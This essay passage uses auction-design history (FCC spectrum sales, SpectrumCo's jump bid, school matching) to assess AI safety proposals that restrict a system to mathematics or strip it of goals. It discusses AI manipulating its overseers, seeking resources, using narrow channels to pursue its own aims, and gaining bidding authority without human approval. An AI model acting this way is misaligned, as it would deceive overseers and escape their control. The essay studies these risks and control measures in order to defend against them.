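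### Rubinstein's doubt

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein thinks game theory gives no practical advice. In Roell's interview *The best books on Game Theory*, he compares models to fables, which can change how people see a situation but can't be used to decide what to do tomorrow. He says he has never seen a game theorist use the theory to give better advice than a layman could, and he rejects the description of the 1994 auctions as a triumph for game theory. In his view, people confuse the power of the theory with the talents of the theorists, some of whom are brilliant and practical.

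The cases give him considerable support. Doctors devised a stable matching procedure eleven years before mathematicians published one, and Google's engineers fixed the worst of the bid cycling without an equilibrium model. Surgeons arranged kidney exchanges before economists joined them. SpectrumCo's advisers relied on a pattern in company budgets that no theorem predicts, and Klemperer argues that most good auction design is elementary economics.

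But Rubinstein claims that there are no examples, so one is enough to refute him. In the matching experiment, almost a quarter of the medical students failed to work out for themselves that they should rank truthfully. Anyone who knew the theorem could have told them. The advice comes from the proof, and a clever person who didn't know the proof might easily have recommended some plausible trick. The oil industry provides weaker evidence of the same kind. Wilson, who later advised companies bidding for leases, found decision makers "often more interested in 'bidding to win'" than in improving their valuations.

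Rubinstein is more convincing about the kind of problem he has in mind, such as how the West and Iran might reach an agreement. Diplomats can change the subject, bring in another country or walk out, and they may not agree afterwards on who won.

### The conditions that recur

The successful cases differ from diplomacy in five ways. They had written, enforced rules, a set of moves that a designer could list, and an outcome that was at least partly measurable. The designers had data on whatever the theory left open, or could produce some in a laboratory, and they worked for a client with the authority to act. Yahoo and the medical match met all five conditions. These conditions don't guarantee success, since the FCC met most of them when it sold the C block on ruinous credit terms. They are also easier to see in famous successes than in designs that nobody wrote about.

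Australia had written rules in 1993, but they did not hold bidders to their bids. If a winner withdrew, the licence went to the next-highest bid. According to Roth, the winning newcomer had also made the next-highest bids, and it withdrew its bids one by one until it got the licences for far less. Requiring a deposit would have made these withdrawals expensive.

In Switzerland, the important move took place outside the auction, when two of the last five bidders merged just before the sale. A designer can sometimes limit the moves bidders can make, as the FCC did when it made bidders choose from a few set amounts instead of naming their own, but only a government can forbid a merger.

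Boston's school system could count how many children got into a school they had listed, but it couldn't measure how much better off those children were. That makes it hard to settle the argument between those who wanted to protect unsophisticated families and those who wanted to let parents take risks for a favourite school.

In 1994 the FCC lacked data on how much more the licences were worth together than apart. In later experiments, selling licences individually became less efficient as this extra value grew, while package auctions were largely unaffected.

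No single client had authority over the whole design of California's electricity market. Economists helped design parts of it, while politicians and regulators kept control of the rest. Wholesale prices could rise while retail prices were capped, so the utilities had to buy power for much more than they could charge for it and came close to bankruptcy.

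## What the cases imply for AI restricted to mathematics or one domain

Some AI safety researchers want to build systems that are very good at mathematics or science but know little about people. They worry mainly about manipulation, because a system that understands how people think is better able to deceive the people in charge of it. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made this case in a 2019 essay. Garrabrant later based it mostly on oversight. He thought people might learn to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about humans, but he saw no hope of telling whether a system that thinks about humans all the time is trying to help or manipulate them. He concluded that it would be easier to forbid all thinking about people than only the harmful kind.

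Rohin Shah, who debated the idea with Garrabrant, was more sceptical. People can make a system safer by checking how it reasons and correcting it, but the system then learns about people from the corrections. Shah also thought the protection would weaken as systems became more capable. A very intelligent system with goals of its own would probably seek more resources, which would give it a reason to study the people who control those resources. He still favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. Both men thought a system with no models of people was unlikely to succeed, but Garrabrant, who was more pessimistic about the alternatives, still wanted researchers to try.

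Evan Hubinger used the term STEM AI for a system trained only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Researchers would inspect its internal workings to make sure it considered nothing else. He saw two weaknesses in the idea. Such a system might build another without the same limits, and it couldn't help anyone make other AI systems safe, since that requires thinking about people. He also noted that the technology it produced could give its owners a decisive strategic advantage.

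Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, the "behaviorist genie", appears on the reference site Arbital. This AI would understand objects and technology but could model minds, possibly including its own, only in ways its designers had approved. The restriction should make it harder for the AI to manipulate its programmers or improve itself, and should stop it from simulating people in such detail that the simulations could suffer. A serious drawback is that the AI could not use psychology to work out what people want. The designers would also need a reliable way to detect every attempt to model a human, or anything that humans had partly affected. Paul Christiano commented on the page that the idea seemed unlikely to become relevant, so it was not yet worth much thought.

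The best-developed recent proposal would limit an AI's goals and means of acting rather than its domain. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues explain that an agent needs both, along with intelligence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced the proposed system, Scientist AI, which would only estimate the probabilities of answers to questions. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that a system can predict how people plan and deceive without having goals of its own. Its training would never reward it for what happens after people act on its answers. They prove that, under certain assumptions, such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

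### The argument from auction theory

The history of auctions suggests an argument against relying on ignorance of people for safety:

1. Auction theory is mathematics.
2. People have used it to make large strategic gains.
3. A system that mastered mathematics would master auction theory.
4. Such a system would therefore hold strategic power, even if it had never learned anything about people.

The theorems are mathematics about agents. Each bidder in a model knows what an item is worth to them, has a set of possible bids and wants to gain as much as possible. Any system that learns game theory learns this simple picture of a person, so a system taught all of mathematics can't be kept entirely free of models of people. The picture is crude but can still be worth a lot of money. In the main part of their model, Bulow and colleagues treated SpectrumCo's rivals as "passive automata" that stay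 in until the price passes their value, and this was enough to show why SpectrumCo should push up the coastal prices first.

The picture can also be badly wrong. *How to Do Things with Experimental Economics* (Guala 2007) gives a standard example. Two people choose separately whether to cooperate. Each gets 5 if both cooperate and 2 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that person gets 0 and the other gets 10. Refusing pays more whatever the other person does, so standard theory predicts that both will refuse. But in laboratory experiments, many people cooperate. If half did, the average payoff would be 4.25, more than twice the predicted 2.

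This mistake would not hurt a player, because refusing is still the most profitable choice, but it would badly hurt a designer, who has to predict what other people will do. In 1994 the FCC's designers had to get those predictions partly from experiments, as Plott (1997) recounts in *Laboratory Experimental Testbeds*. According to Knowledge Problem's *FCC Auction Design*, the experimental economists David Porter and Vernon Smith point out that some of the behaviour that later surprised the FCC, including jump bids, parking and retaliatory bids, had already appeared in laboratories. A system with no information about real people could let simulated bidders learn by playing each other, but it could not check whether people behave the same way.

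Strategy-proof rules are the best reply to this, because a designer who uses them doesn't have to predict how participants will bid, but the designer still has to describe the participants correctly. Suppose a bidder values licence A at $200 million and licence B at $100 million but has only $150 million to spend. Under the VCG mechanism, the bidder might report the most it can pay, which is 150 for A, 100 for B and 150 for the pair. These reports imply that B adds nothing once the bidder has A. If a rival values A at 60 and B at 40, the bidder wins A for 60 and the rival gets B, although the bidder could have afforded both for 100 and made 60 more in profit. The theorem that truthful reporting is best assumes that bidders can pay what the items are worth to them, and a designer has to find out from the market whether they can.

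### What SpectrumCo needed to know

SpectrumCo is the hardest case for the view that a system restricted to mathematics would be harmless. Its budget forecast used only public bids and arithmetic that a spreadsheet could do. From round 15 onwards, the total of all current bids was always within 10 percent of final revenue, even though prices were still 40 percent below their final level.

The advisers could not have learned from the spreadsheet alone whether to trust its forecast. They trusted it because total bids had levelled off in most earlier FCC auctions. In one of the ten sales they examined, however, total bids came within 10 percent of final revenue only after the high bids had reached 82 percent of it. Bulow and colleagues warn against applying the forecast mechanically, and Google's bid two years later is a good example of why.

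Still, the record of earlier auctions is just a table of numbers, and a system could find the pattern in it without knowing that the bidders were phone companies, or even people. A behaviorist genie would have to refuse the table because humans had affected the numbers, and it would have to refuse nearly all economic data for the same reason. I expect any system useful enough to sell would accept the table.

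The jump bid depended much more on knowledge of people. The model showed which prices to raise first, but the timing relied on knowing how slowly a rival's senior managers could approve a larger bid.

Even the model's advice depended on having the right facts. In the advisers' example of a pair of licences worth 10, where A will cost up to 10 and B up to 6, buying both regardless of price makes an average profit of 2, while the best plan makes 2.533. A bidder who knows the theory perfectly but swaps the two price ranges will plan to quit if A reaches 2 and B reaches 6 with both rivals still bidding. B's rival always drops out by 6, so the bidder always buys both and makes an average of 2, losing the whole benefit of the theory.

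### Mastering the mathematics

AI can already do mathematics far harder than auction theory. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reported that five leading journals had accepted human-written articles containing proofs from Axiom Math's software. In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, but added in their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), that the earlier human work behind it had not received proper credit. These successes don't show that STEM AI is possible, because today's leading general models learned from a large part of the internet, including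 much writing about people.

Auction designers therefore no longer lack theory, and for simple auctions they haven't lacked it for decades. Vickrey's paper had been available since 1961, yet New Zealand sold a television licence for nothing. Klemperer found most of the advanced literature of little use for designing real auctions, and a brilliant mathematician with no other knowledge would probably add mainly to that literature.

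Greater mathematical skill would help most with hard calculations. The solver for the incentive auction may have saved the FCC billions of dollars, and an AI limited to mathematics and computing might have written a better one. But someone would have had to identify the problem to solve and supply the list of 2.7 million forbidden channel combinations.

In Yudkowsky's unfinished dialogue *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, Alice proposes an AI that can only use the standard axioms of mathematics to prove theorems chosen in advance. A separate program checks each proof and outputs a single 0 or 1. Bob agrees that this might be safe but calls it useless, because most of his research is thinking up the theorems. Much of the work in market design is also thinking up what to prove. Economists defined locally envy-free bids only after looking at how Google sold advertising, and the proofs were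 not especially difficult once they had the definition.

Bob underestimates how useful a restricted AI would be, at least for markets. A school system that has already written an admission procedure would benefit from a reliable yes-or-no answer on whether the procedure is strategy-proof. But Bob fears that if Alice lets the AI suggest its own theorems, it could use the suggestions to influence how people build later AI systems.

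### The system's leverage and its users' leverage

Knowing auction theory is not enough to give an AI system leverage of its own. The system would also need a goal, enough knowledge of the game it was in and a way to affect the outcome, and mathematics provides none of these. The system's users could gain leverage even if the system had none, because they can supply the goal and the data and then act on the answer.

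SpectrumCo's advisers were in roughly the same position as an AI restricted to mathematics. They could not bid without their client, and the client kept the licences. A company with a capable mathematical system could remove the names from its bid records, ask the system for the most profitable next bid and place it. Withholding information about people from the system would do little to stop this, since the company already knows who its rivals are.

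A system with no goals would not stop it either. Suppose SpectrumCo had asked a Scientist AI how likely Wireless DBS was to quit if the coastal prices doubled. An honest probability would have been extremely valuable to SpectrumCo and bad for Wireless DBS. Bengio and colleagues explicitly leave deliberate misuse out of their safety argument. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also excludes larger systems that act on the predictions, though the organisation is working on such systems.

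Whether the system's help is good for anyone besides the user depends on who the user is. The surgeons who arranged kidney exchanges used theory to help patients, and hardly anyone lost by it. But a bidder's gain usually comes from a rival or the seller, and a search engine's gain from a higher reserve price comes largely from advertisers.

An adviser can also gain influence by telling the truth. Pacific Telephone paid for seminars that taught its competitors about the winner's curse, a real effect, and they may have bid less as a result. A system with goals could choose which true theorems to show people. To choose well, it would have to predict their reactions, so its ignorance of people would offer some protection. That protection might not last, because a far more capable system could perhaps learn a lot about people from their questions.

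We can't tell from past cases how much protection this ignorance gives, because every theorist in them was a person who already understood other people.

### What to restrict

Developers could restrict a system's knowledge of theory, its access to domain data, the channels through which it gives advice, or its authority to act. Withholding the theory looks like the weakest option. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering training data works better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Auction theory is a small part of mathematics, and a system that knows calculus and probability could work out much of it from the definitions. Deriving the equilibrium of a simple first-price auction, for example, takes a few lines. Removing the theory would also remove the proofs that students and doctors can safely rank their choices truthfully.

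Domain data mattered far more in the cases. Oil companies with a neighboring tract profited from leases on which outsiders, who could read the same theory, roughly broke even. Yahoo could not have calculated its reserve prices without several weeks of bids. Developers can also keep some knowledge out of a model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an experiment with 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on filtered data. The models resisted attempts to give them dangerous biological capabilities, even after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (fragments of text) about biological threats.

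This is encouraging for biology but less so for auctions, where a user can supply the data along with the question. The American sale in which companies hid licence numbers in their bids produced only 23,157 bids, which fit easily into a spreadsheet. A user can also combine several narrow systems, and some researchers already propose families of small specialist models that each handle part of a problem. The incentive auction shows how much combining specialists can achieve, since it needed economists, radio engineers and computer scientists who could not have designed it separately.

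Restricting the channels for advice has a similar limit. The most valuable advice SpectrumCo received could have been a one-word answer to whether the smaller licences would end up cheaper. A narrow channel can therefore be worth a lot of money to a user who knows what to ask. A narrow channel also makes it harder for the system to pursue its own aims, but perhaps less than one would expect. US West threatened McLeod using the last three digits of a bid, which carry about ten bits of information. The threat worked because both companies knew the licence numbers and what each of them wanted. The FCC later limited bidders to nine amounts, which cut the information in each bid to about three bits.

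Authority to act mattered most in these cases, because every gain depended on somebody who could place the bids, change the rules or carry out the operations. Good advice achieved nothing when that person refused it. For example, the Swiss government's economists recommended a high reserve price, but the government set a low one. The cases therefore best support withholding authority from a system that might have goals of its own, followed by withholding domain data. This inference from human advisers may not hold for a system that is much better than they were at persuading people.

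Withholding authority from the system does not constrain users who already have considerable authority. The remedies for those users are ordinary ones, such as the FCC's spectrum cap, competition law and the court-appointed monitor who will oversee Google's ad exchange.

People can also keep authority much more easily in some markets than in others. SpectrumCo's managers had two hours between rounds, long enough to read a recommendation and reject it. An ad exchange finishes an auction in milliseconds, so no person can approve each bid, and advertisers already leave many of the decisions to software. Competition could lead companies in slower markets to do the same. If a system's forecasts had beaten the staff's for several years, a company would have good reason to let it bid, and the system would have gained that authority without manipulating anyone.
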